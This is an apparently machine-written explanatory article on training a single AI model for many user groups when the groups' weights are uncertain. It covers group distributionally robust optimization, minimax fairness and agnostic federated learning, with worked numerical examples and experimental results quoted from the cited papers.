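# Training AI for many people when the weight of each group is uncertain

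## Groups, losses and the weights between them

Most AI systems, such as translation apps, speech recognisers and chatbots, serve all their users with a single model, which is a set of learned numbers. A change to those numbers that helps some users often makes the system worse for others, so whoever trains the model needs a rule for trading one group's losses against another's. The usual rule is a weighted average of the groups' losses, but people often do not know what the weights should be, or disagree about them. Research on robustness and fairness in machine learning bears on this problem, as does social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) connects the two fields, arguing that aligning an AI system (getting it to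 behave as people want) becomes a problem of social choice once its decisions affect more than one person.

### What training minimises

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. Lower is better. If the model predicts house prices, the loss can be the squared gap between the predicted price and the real one. If it is a language model, the example is a piece of text with its last token cut off (a token is a word or part of one), and the loss is high when the model gave the missing token a low probability. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, treats both as one problem. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, each example is an input $x^i$ with a right answer $y^i$, and the aim is to find the parameters that make the summed loss smallest:

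$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x^i), y^i)$$

The standard method is gradient descent. The computer finds the direction that lowers the sum fastest, moves the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats. On large datasets, each step uses a random sample of the examples. The only goal is to lower the sum, so a step that raises the loss on some examples but lowers it by more on others counts as progress, regardless of who the examples came from.

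Now sort the examples by group. A group is a set of people, or the data that stands for them, whose losses count together. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, define a group's loss $F_a$ as the average loss over that group's own examples. If group $a$ supplied $n_a$ of the $n$ examples, the average loss over the whole dataset is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x^i), y^i) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,F_a$$

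So each group's loss enters the average multiplied by the group's share of the data. Whoever collected the data fixed these weights, often without meaning to.

A group's share of the data can be tiny. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained models to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which 1,387 show blond men. Blond men therefore have a weight of about 0.0085. If a change to the model raised the loss on blond men by 0.5 and lowered it on everyone else by 0.005, the average loss would fall, and ordinary training would favour the change.

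If one model had the lowest attainable loss for every group, it would be the best choice under any weights, and a small weight would do a group no harm. Weights matter when different groups are best served by different models, and deployed systems do serve groups unequally. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, reports exam-style test scores in other languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. An earlier version of the page listed Hindi at 92.4% to 96.8%, depending on the model, and Yoruba at 52.7% to 80.3%. These figures don't separate the effect of Yoruba's share of the training data from other causes of the gap.

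### Weight vectors, the simplex and the admissible set

The data shares are one example of a weight vector, which is a list of non-negative numbers, one per group, that sum to one and set how much each group's loss counts. Given a weight vector $w$, a model's weighted loss is $\sum_a w_a F_a$. The set of all weight vectors is called the simplex. With two groups it is a line segment from (1, 0), where only the first group counts, to (0, 1), where only the second does. With three groups it is a triangle, and each corner gives one group all the weight.

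Developers of language models routinely work with points on the simplex, though their groups are usually kinds of text. They divide the training corpus into domains such as web pages, books and code, and choose a mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines a mixture as a weight vector whose entries are the probabilities of sampling from each domain. *LinMix* (2026) takes each domain's natural share of the corpus as the starting point, which developers then adjust. A common adjustment flattens the shares so that a dominant source such as CommonCrawl, a very large scrape of the web, does not take up most of the training. Developers therefore already treat the data share as a default that they may override, but they override it to improve the model's performance rather than to treat groups of people well.

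In later training, the weights apply directly to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model towards the responses the raters prefer. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, point out that the make-up of the rater pool implicitly determines whose values the model learns, and that the pool often consists of whoever was easy to recruit.

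One dataset can be weighted in several ways. Averaging over all comparisons counts a rater who judged 200 pairs ten times as much as one who judged 20, while averaging within each rater first counts all raters equally. To match a population, Sana and colleagues weighted each rater by the chance of being drawn in a hypothetical lottery that selects panels of 145 raters resembling US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. They compared the resulting models with principles that a separate, representative US panel had written. Models trained with these weights came closer to the principles than models trained on the unweighted pool, and models trained on a single drawn panel came closer still. The choice of weights therefore changes what a model does, but this result doesn't show that these weights were the right ones, because the principles also came from Americans.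 Someone who thinks users elsewhere should count would want a different standard.

The admissible set is the set of weight vectors that nobody has yet ruled out. If the weights are certain, it contains a single vector, and if nothing is known about them, it is the full simplex. Most real cases are in between. For example, a developer might be confident that one of two groups should get between a third and two thirds of the weight, but have no view about where in that range.

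### Four models for two groups

In an invented example, a developer has four models to choose from and two groups to serve, North and South.

| Model | Loss for North | Loss for South | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.415 |

South is the harder group. The lowest loss any of the four models reaches is 0.40 for South and 0.10 for North. With equal weights, A has the lowest weighted loss, but it is only 0.01 lower than B's, and A has the highest loss of the four for South.

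Without settling the weights, the developer can rule out any model that is not Pareto-optimal. A model is Pareto-optimal when no other model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. A fifth model with losses of 0.25 and 0.55 would be ruled out, since B is better for both groups. But all four models in the table are Pareto-optimal. North's loss rises and South's falls at each step from A to B to D to C, so switching between any two models makes one group worse off.

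Tanji and colleagues trained simple classifiers on three samples of employment data, with men and women as the groups. They added a penalty for unfairness to the loss, which is a common way to make a model fairer. In all three samples the penalised models fell well short of the test of Pareto optimality, meaning that another available model would have served one group better without serving the other worse. Minimising a weighted sum of the group losses avoids this under mild conditions, and ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the data, does exactly that.

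Pareto optimality can rule out wasteful options, but it can't rank the ones that remain. Following welfare economics, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) treats reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome as a matter of efficiency and choosing among such outcomes as a matter of equity, which requires a value judgement. The developer with four models faces only the question of equity, and the usual way to answer it is to specify each group's weight.

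### Why the weights are uncertain

Sometimes the developer does not know who will use the system. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, study models that learn from data held on many people's phones. Standard practice pools the data, so each source counts in proportion to the number of examples it supplied, which depends on chance factors such as whether a phone was charging or had a connection. They imagine a developer whose data comes mostly from expensive phones, 70% of them used by software engineers and other technical people, even though such people are a small minority of phone users worldwide. The pooled average would fit the engineers, so Mohri and colleagues treat the true mix of users as an unknown point, either anywhere on the simplex or in some chosen part of it.

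This is a question of fact, and evidence can narrow it. If the developer also trusts some probabilities for the possible mixes, the problem largely goes away. A weighted loss is linear in the weights, so a model's expected loss over several possible weight vectors equals its loss at their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a w_a F_a\Big] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[w_a]\,F_a$$

If South is equally likely to make up 20% or 60% of users, a developer who cares about the expected result can train as if the figure were 40%. The problem is harder when nobody has reliable probabilities, or when a good average result would not make up for a poor one under the bad mix.

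Even with a perfect census of users, developers would still have to decide how much each group should count. They could weight every person equally, or every language community equally, which gives each member of a small community more weight. They could also favour people who are badly off, or people with more at stake, since a mistake about a drug dose matters more than one about a recipe. Rosenfeld and Xu model the weights as something a planner chooses, and they argue that uniform weights are as much a choice as any others. They reason that a model of limited capacity cannot be right about everyone, so accurate predictions are scarce, and the choice of model determines who gets them.

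Equal weight per person may be the obvious neutral default, but averaging over data achieves it only if each person supplied the same number of examples. Collecting more data will not settle disagreements between people with different moral views about who should come first. It is also much less clear what a probability over weightings would mean for these disagreements than for uncertainty about user numbers.

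Finally, the groups' losses may have no common scale. A weighted sum assumes that a loss of 0.1 means the same in North as in South. Adding the losses makes sense when they are prediction errors in the same unit, even if the errors hurt one group more, but it may not when they represent how satisfied people are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the exact condition. Let $W_i$ be person $i$'s welfare, and suppose that the numbers $a_iW_i + b_i$, with $a_i$ positive, would describe that person just as well. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss is meaningful if everyone must share the same multiplier $a_i$, but not if the multiplier can differ from person to person. The constants $b_i$ can differ either way, because each one shifts all the options equally.

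An unknown scale for a group's losses therefore has the same effect as an unknown weight. Doubling all of South's losses while keeping the weights equal ranks the models in the same order as using the original losses with weights of one third for North and two thirds for South.

An obvious fix is to give every person's best outcome the value 1 and their worst the value 0. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when both get what they want, someone content with cheap food then counts as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, which is not obviously fair.

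Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, report a broad consensus among economists that comparing utility between people requires value judgements from outside. They try to get further using only people's preferences. They look for a common unit, which is something, real or notional, such that adding $t$ units of it raises everybody's utility by exactly $t$. Money would qualify if the value of an extra pound to each person didn't depend on how much they already had. Several such units may exist, and the totals they produce will generally rank the options differently, so somebody still has to choose between them. Caradonna and Raines also don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. Their method can shrink the admissible set a good deal without reducing it to one vector.

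### What a developer can do about it

One response is to fix a single weighting, either the groups' shares of the data or a more considered choice, and train on the weighted sum of losses. Another is to choose the model whose worst weighted loss over the admissible set is lowest. If that set is the full simplex, this means training for whichever group fares worst. A third is to rank one model above another only where every admissible weighting agrees, and to leave the other pairs unranked. This is in the spirit of Sen (1970), who observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that people often make judgements that need some comparison between persons but not a complete one.

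## Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Suppose the developer with four models cannot rule out any weighting of North and South, so it picks the model whose worst weighted loss is lowest. Researchers call this rule group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. DRO in general means choosing the decision whose worst expected loss, over a set of probability distributions, is lowest. In group DRO, the distributions are all the possible mixtures of the groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) illustrates DRO with a firm that plans its inventory for the usual level of demand and can lose a great deal if it runs short during a rare surge.

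### Why the worst weighting falls on one group

Write $F_a(\theta)$ for group $a$'s loss and $\Delta$ for the full simplex. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in \Delta} \sum_a w_a F_a(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_a F_a(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted loss is an average of the group losses. It cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it equals that loss when the group with the highest loss has all the weight. So at least one worst weighting is always at a corner of the simplex, and there is no need to search the interior.

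In the four-model example, South has the higher loss under every model, so the worst weighting always puts all the weight on South. The worst-group losses are 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.47 for D, so the rule picks C. C lowers South's loss by 0.20 and raises North's by 0.28 compared with A, the choice under equal weights.

The rule guards against the possibility that every user lives in South only because nobody has ruled it out, and the developer need not believe it. If some weightings are ruled out, the worst remaining one can include more than one group, and the choice of model can change.

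### How the training works

With a neural network, the developer cannot list the candidate models and compare them. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a current model and a current weight vector, and update both over and over. In outline, each round has three steps:

1. Measure the groups' losses under the current model.
2. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one. Groups with high losses gain weight.
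3. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the newly weighted loss.

In symbols, with step sizes $\eta_w$ and $\eta_\theta$:

$$w_a \leftarrow \frac{w_a\, e^{\eta_w F_a(\theta)}}{\sum_b w_b\, e^{\eta_w F_b(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_a w_a \nabla F_a(\theta)$$

In practice, each round uses a small random sample of examples. An earlier algorithm switched at each step to whichever group had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it could be unstable. Shifting the weights gradually helps with this and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

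Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, describe a version in which step 3 finds the best model for the current weights outright. The four-model example is small enough to run this version by hand. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, it goes as follows:

| Round | Weight on North | Weight on South | Best model for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
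| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | B |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.63 | C |

Under A, South's loss is 0.50 higher than North's, so after the first round South's weight grows relative to North's by a factor of $e^{0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 1.28$. This makes B the best model. After two rounds of B, North's weight falls below about 0.385, the point below which C is better than B, and C remains the best model in every later round. The final output is drawn at random from the models of all rounds. After 100 rounds, these are A once, B twice and C 97 times, so South's expected loss is 0.404, close to the best possible 0.40.

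We can show why this works in general with a game between a learner, who picks models to keep the weighted loss low, and an adversary, who picks weights to raise it. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-group loss that any model, or any random mix of models, can reach. A model or mix that reaches $V$ has a weighted loss of at most $V$ under all weights. The learner's best reply in each round does at least as well, so the weighted loss averaged over the rounds is at most $V$. The multiplicative update guarantees that this average is within a small $\varepsilon$ of what the best fixed weighting would have achieved for the adversary over the same rounds. That weighting puts everything on the group with the highest average loss, so no group's average loss exceeds $V + \varepsilon$.

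Diana and colleagues show that $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough for $K$ groups. For ten groups and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this is about 11,500 rounds, each of which requires solving a complete training problem. That is practical for linear regression, which a computer can solve exactly and quickly, but impractical for a large neural network. Large networks need the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which takes small steps instead of solving a complete training problem each round, but their proof that it converges covers only convex losses.

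### The least favourable weighting

A loss is convex if blending two settings of the parameters never gives a higher loss than the same blend of their two losses. With convex losses (and mild conditions on the set of models), it makes no difference whether the learner or the adversary moves first:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_a w_a F_a(\theta) \;=\; \max_{w} \min_\theta \sum_a w_a F_a(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is maximised by the least favourable weighting, $w^*$, for which the lowest achievable loss is highest. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in the convex case the robust model also minimises the loss under such a fixed weighting. A developer who hedges over every weighting therefore gets a model that someone certain of $w^*$ could also have chosen.

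In the four-model example, $w^*$ gives South all the weight. No model has a loss below 0.40 on South, whereas A reaches 0.35 under equal weights. In richer families of models, $w^*$ usually gives weight to several groups. If a small change to the model can always trade one group's loss against another's, training lowers the highest loss until it meets a second one, and the worst-off groups end up with equal losses. Finding $w^*$ is not a shortcut, because it means solving the robust problem in another form.

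Without convexity, there may be no fixed weighting of the groups for which minimising the weighted loss gives the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case where the robust model has a worst-group loss of 0.6, while minimising the weighted loss under any fixed weighting gives a model with a worst-group loss of 1.0. The same happens when choosing among three models whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no weighting selects the third, although it has the lowest worst-group loss.

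Randomising avoids this. A coin toss between the first two models gives both groups an expected loss of 0.5, which is better than 0.6. This is why the learner in Diana and colleagues' game may mix models. The gain depends on a new toss for each query, because a single toss before release would leave one group with a loss of 1.

It is less clear how much this matters for neural networks. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) treats them as effectively convex because a big enough network can reproduce the average of any two networks' outputs. But a network of fixed size may not be able to, and its loss is not convex in its parameters. It seems safer not to assume that a suitable fixed weighting exists.

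### Worst-group accuracy in the 2019 experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets where a misleading cue gives the right answer for most examples. One was CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs with few blond men. For Waterbirds, they pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water that mostly matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, which the model must classify by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, but in the smallest group, 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, such a word is present and the first sentence implies the second.

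The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group. Strong regularization here means a large penalty on parameter size for the two image datasets and stopping training early for MultiNLI.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, strong regularization | 21.3 | 37.8 | 66.0 |
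| Group DRO, strong regularization | 84.6 | 86.7 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all elsewhere. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those of the rare groups. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, changing the groups' weights has little effect. The networks still did much worse on the rare groups than on the common ones, but only on new examples.

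Strong regularization stops the network from fitting every training example, so a better fit on one group can again mean a worse fit on another, and the weights matter. Ordinary training then does poorly on the rare groups, which is why its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO prevents this, though its average accuracy was about one point lower than that of ordinary training at standard settings.

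Since overfitting is worst for small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_a}$ to each group's loss, where $n_a$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy dropped by three points.

Sampling every group equally often, a much simpler method that amounts to a fixed weighting, came close on two of the datasets. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO with the same wider search over settings. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling can give too much weight to small groups that are easy to learn, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights to each group's loss during training.

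Each group combines a right answer with a misleading cue, such as "blond" with "male". The results show that the method can correct a model's reliance on a known misleading cue, but they are weaker evidence about groups of users who want different things from a system.

### The cost of small groups

Each added group makes the guarantee more expensive. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that in the convex case the number of examples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-group loss grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

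$$\frac{G^2D^2 + K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $D$ measures the size of the parameter space and $G$ how steeply the loss can change. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times the data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) reaches nearly the best possible rate while letting the number of examples vary from round to round, which makes the method easier to run but no less hungry for data.

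Fewer draws are needed if only a few groups can have the highest loss. Suppose that under every model at most $\beta$ groups have losses clearly above the rest. Nguyen and colleagues show that $\beta$ can then replace $K$ in the formula, after some initial draws to identify those groups. They tested this on US census records of 48,842 people, divided into ten groups by race and gender, by predicting who earns more than $50,000. Their method needed fewer than 400,000 draws to reach a precision that an earlier algorithm barely reached with nearly a million.

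More than 60% of those draws came from one group, the 186 women whom the census lists as American Indian or Eskimo. The algorithm could draw the same women repeatedly because the experiment treated the records as the whole population. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for people outside the dataset needs data from new people. Without that data, the developer risks the overfitting that Sagawa and colleagues encountered.

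### Groups that change and groups without labels

Group DRO allows for a change in the mixture of groups but treats the data within each group as fixed. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) also train against the worst distribution close to each group's own data. Using similar census data, they trained on people spread evenly over education levels and tested on the natural spread. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with their method.

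The last step is about as large as the variation between their ten runs, so this test alone is weak evidence for the extra layer. The advantage was larger when they varied the share of educated people in the test data, with group DRO at 40 to 45% and their method at 60 to 63%. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes*, point out that some groups are more exposed to such shifts than others, and they learn how large a shift to guard against for each group.

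The training also requires a label for each example's group, and these labels are often unavailable. A common substitute is to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. If an early model relies on a shortcut, most of its mistakes are on examples where the shortcut fails. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate this for a case where the shortcut is right for 95% of examples and the model follows it 98% of the time. The examples where the shortcut fails are 5% of the data but about 72% of the mistakes.

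Methods that use group labels only to choose settings or to retrain the last layer do fairly well. In the results that Garg and colleagues collect from earlier papers, they reach 86.7 to 92.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.1 to 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO. Methods that use no group labels lose more accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 79.1% on Waterbirds for one established method of this kind, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. When every training image matched bird and background, leaving no exceptions to learn from, the same method reached 61.5%.

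Even a few labels can be hard to get. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods with little data and very rare minority groups, as in medical imaging. Labelling by hand was often infeasible, and the automated tool struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The data reserved for choosing settings also contained too few minority examples to choose them reliably. Many published studies avoid this last problem by using datasets with plenty of minority examples.

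### Minimax fairness

Fairness researchers arrived at the same objective for a different reason. A common fairness rule requires equal error rates across groups. If one group is harder to predict, meeting this rule may require making the model worse for the others. Minimax fairness instead minimises the error of the worst-off group and allows other groups to have lower error.

Diana and colleagues compared the two rules on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The minimax model had error rates between about 0.295 and 0.325 across groups defined by race and sex. The model with equalised errors had error rates of 0.38 to 0.39, so the minimax model was more accurate for every group. These error rates were measured on the training data, so they show what the two rules select rather than how well the models would predict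 for new people.

Minimising the worst group's loss can reduce average accuracy much more than it did in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups formed by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. They included the outcome because ordinary training performed poorly on patients who died. Ordinary training had an accuracy of 89.5% on average and 19.0% in the worst group. The minimax model raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, but the average fell to 76.2%. Sampling all groups equally achieved most of that improvement, with 66.8% in the worst group, and the average fell less, to 79.4%. On the census income data, there was little trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy, and every method they tried performed about the same.

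A developer who finds the increase in average loss too high can instead cap every group's loss and minimise the average loss subject to that cap. With a cap of 0.50, the developer in the four-model example would choose B. Diana and colleagues train such a model by raising a group's extra weight while its loss is above the cap and lowering it once the loss falls below the cap.

### Harm that helps nobody

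Considering only the worst-off group's loss can make another group worse off without helping anyone. If we add a model E to the example, with a loss of 0.40 for both groups, it ties with C on worst-group loss, even though C is better for North and just as good for South. A developer who follows the rule literally could therefore pick E over C.

The rule does guarantee weak Pareto optimality, which *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) defines to mean that no other model lowers every group's loss at once. E meets this definition because no other model gives South a lower loss. Training can run into the same problem, because the weights of groups with losses below the maximum shrink towards zero, and training then does little to lower those losses.

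Adding a second criterion solves this problem. Martinez and colleagues choose the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest loss for the worst-off group, which excludes E. Diana and colleagues break ties by overall error. Either criterion resolves the objection, which applies more strongly to equal error rates because they can require harm of this kind.

With three or more groups, models with the same worst loss can treat the remaining groups very differently. Among the models with the lowest worst loss, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, choose those with the lowest second-worst loss, then those with the lowest third-worst, and so on.

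This refinement is sensitive to small errors. In an example adapted from Diana and colleagues, one model has losses of (0.50, 0.50, 0) for three groups, a second has (0.52, 0, 0.50), and the developer may mix them at random. The lowest possible worst loss is 0.50, and only the first model reaches it. Suppose the developer misjudges this minimum and allows 0.51. An even mix, with losses of (0.51, 0.25, 0.25), is then allowed, and the rule selects it because its second-worst loss is lower. An error of 0.01 has raised the third group's loss from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues give a definition that tolerates such errors. To make the training tractable, they also limit the sum of the $k$ highest losses rather than the $k$-th highest alone.

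Another complaint is that the rule would accept a large loss for North in return for a tiny gain for South. No tie-break resolves this, because the trade does help South. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much priority the worst-off should have.

### Who counts as a group

The choice of groups can decide the result. If the developer treats everyone as one group (with equal numbers in North and South), the worst-group loss is the average loss and the rule picks A. With North and South separate, it picks C. Suppose the developer then splits North into equal halves, east and west. C's loss of 0.38 for North is the average of 0.24 in the east and 0.52 in the west, while A, B and D each have almost the same loss in both halves. C's worst-group loss is now 0.52, B's is still 0.50 and D's is still 0.47, so the rule picks D, even though nobody's loss under any model has changed.

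One reply is to protect many groups at once. Diana and colleagues' method allows groups to overlap, so a developer can include women, older people and older women together. It needs group labels only in training, which matters in fields such as credit and insurance, where using them to make predictions can be illegal. But if a developer keeps adding smaller groups, eventually every person is a group. Each group then has too little data to tell a real failure from noise, and the result depends on whoever is hardest to predict. Sagawa and colleagues chose a small number of groups to avoid a related problem, since guarding against too wide a range of distributions produces models built for implausible cases.

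Developers can also define the groups using the model's errors. This catches failures that nobody thought to look for, but mislabelled examples also show up as errors, and a cluster of errors may not match any set of people with a shared claim to better treatment. Small mistakes in defining the groups may matter less, since supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that worst-group accuracy can stay high despite them.

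That helps when everyone agrees which groups to protect and the labels are merely noisy, but not when people disagree about whether to define groups by language, religion or region. An average that counts each person equally avoids this dispute because the average stays the same however people are grouped, but it gives no special protection to a small group that the model serves badly.

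## Training for an unknown mixture of client populations

A developer who wants every user to count equally still has to know how many users each group has. In federated learning, the training data can be a poor guide to these numbers. This method lets many phones, hospitals or other data holders, known as clients, train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, the clients take some training steps on their own data, and those that are available return their updated parameters. The server averages these parameters and starts the next round. This standard procedure is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

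Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that phones join training only under conditions, such as charging, that may not hold when people use the finished model. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) show in *FedeRage* that a plain average of the updates in effect minimises a loss that weights each client in proportion to how often it takes part. In their example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so each of the first three counts six times as much as each of the other two. FedAvg fitted the frequent clients and was less accurate for the others. The server usually doesn't know these probabilities, so it cannot correct for them.

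### Hedging over part of the simplex

The method that Mohri and colleagues propose for this, agnostic federated learning, minimises the worst weighted loss over an admissible set $W$ of client mixes:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in W} \sum_a w_a F_a(\theta)$$

If $W$ is the full simplex, this is the group DRO objective. A smaller $W$ can change which model is best. In the four-model example, suppose South's share of users is between 20% and 60%.

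| What the developer assumes about South's share | Share that decides the choice | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 60%, equally likely | 40% | A |
| Anywhere from 20% to 60% | 60% | B |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 100% | C |

South has the higher loss under every model, so only the upper limit on its share affects the choice of model. The rule picks A if that limit is below about 54.5%, B if it is between that and about 61.5%, and C if it is higher. Moving the limit by a few points can therefore change which model the rule picks.

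As with the full simplex, at least one worst mix is always at a corner of the set, so guarding against a short list of possible mixes gives the same result as guarding against every blend of them.

### What pooling can cost with unlimited data

Mohri and colleagues use two clients with the same number of examples to show that more data does not solve the problem. Every input is identical, and the model only has to give probabilities for the labels 0 and 1. The first client's label is always 1, and the second client's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label.

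Three quarters of the labels in the pooled data are 1, so pooled training gives that label a probability of 3/4. The two clients' losses are then

$$F_1 = \ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.288, \qquad F_2 = \tfrac12 \ln 4 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac43 = \ln\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3} \approx 0.837$$

The agnostic solution gives each label a probability of 1/2, so both clients have a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Its worst-client loss is $\ln(2/\sqrt3) \approx 0.144$ nats lower than that of pooled training. More examples would not close this gap, because pooled training has already found the best model for an equal mix, which is a different objective from minimizing the worst-client loss.

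However, this protection raises the first client's loss by 0.405, nearly three times as much as it lowers the second client's. If the two use the model equally, the average loss rises from 0.562 to 0.693. The agnostic model has the lower average loss only if the second client accounts for more than about 74% of use, so a developer who can rule that out has no reason to prefer the agnostic model.

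### Skewness and the smallest client

With limited data, hedging has a further cost, because the developer needs accurate loss estimates for every mix in the set. Let $\hat F_a$ be the loss measured on client $a$'s $n_a$ examples, and let $F_a$ now stand for its true expected loss. Mohri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every model and every admissible mix:

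$$\sum_a w_a F_a(\theta) \le \sum_a w_a \hat F_a(\theta) + 2\mathfrak{R}(w) + M\varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{s(w)}{2n}\ln\frac{|W_\varepsilon|}{\delta}}$$

In words, the true loss under the mix is at most the measured loss plus some allowances for error. $\mathfrak{R}(w)$ reflects how easily the family of models can fit random noise, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. $|W_\varepsilon|$ is the number of points in a grid of mixes fine enough that every admissible mix is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The remaining quantity, $s(w)$, is the skewness:

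$$s(w) = \sum_a \frac{w_a^2}{n_a/n} = 1 + \sum_a \frac{(w_a - n_a/n)^2}{n_a/n}$$

Skewness equals 1 when the mix matches the shares of the data, and it grows as the mix moves towards clients with little data. Dividing the total number of examples $n$ by it gives an effective sample size. One of Mohri and colleagues' experiments used census data in which 413 of 32,561 training examples are people with a doctorate. For that dataset, the formula gives:

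| Highest admissible share of people with a doctorate | Skewness | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 29,300 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 8,600 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100% | 79 | 413 |

If a developer is sure that the share won't exceed 5%, the guarantee is based on nearly the whole dataset. If any mixture is allowed (the full simplex), the smallest client determines the effective sample size. Ro and colleagues point out that a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples, so the guarantee for a system with millions of phones would be based on a few hundred examples. The logarithm of the grid size can also grow in proportion to the number of clients.

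The bound is an upper limit, so a high value doesn't prove that the model will do badly. To keep the training from fitting noise in small clients' data, Mohri and colleagues subtract a multiple of $s(w) - 1$ from the quantity that the worst-case mix maximises. A large multiple keeps the weights close to the data shares, and a multiple of zero allows any weights in $W$.

### Grouping clients into domains

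The developer can reduce the number of groups by combining similar clients into domains. For a phone keyboard, Mohri and colleagues suggest domains based on the user's native language or the app they are typing in. Ro and colleagues note that one phone can hold text from several apps but belongs to only one region or language group.

If each client's data is a mixture of the domains' distributions, no client's expected loss can exceed that of the worst domain. A bound on the losses of a few large domains then also holds for millions of clients. The assumption is plausible when the domains are apps, since people differ mainly in how much they use each one. When the domains are regions, it requires every phone in Argentina to have the same distribution of text. The guarantee doesn't cover an Argentine who writes unlike the average Argentine, and that person's loss can be higher than any region's.

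### The algorithm and the first experiments

Mohri and colleagues' training algorithm updates both the model and the weights at every step, as in group DRO, but it changes the weights by addition instead of multiplication:

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_W\big(w + \eta_w \hat F(\theta)\big)$$

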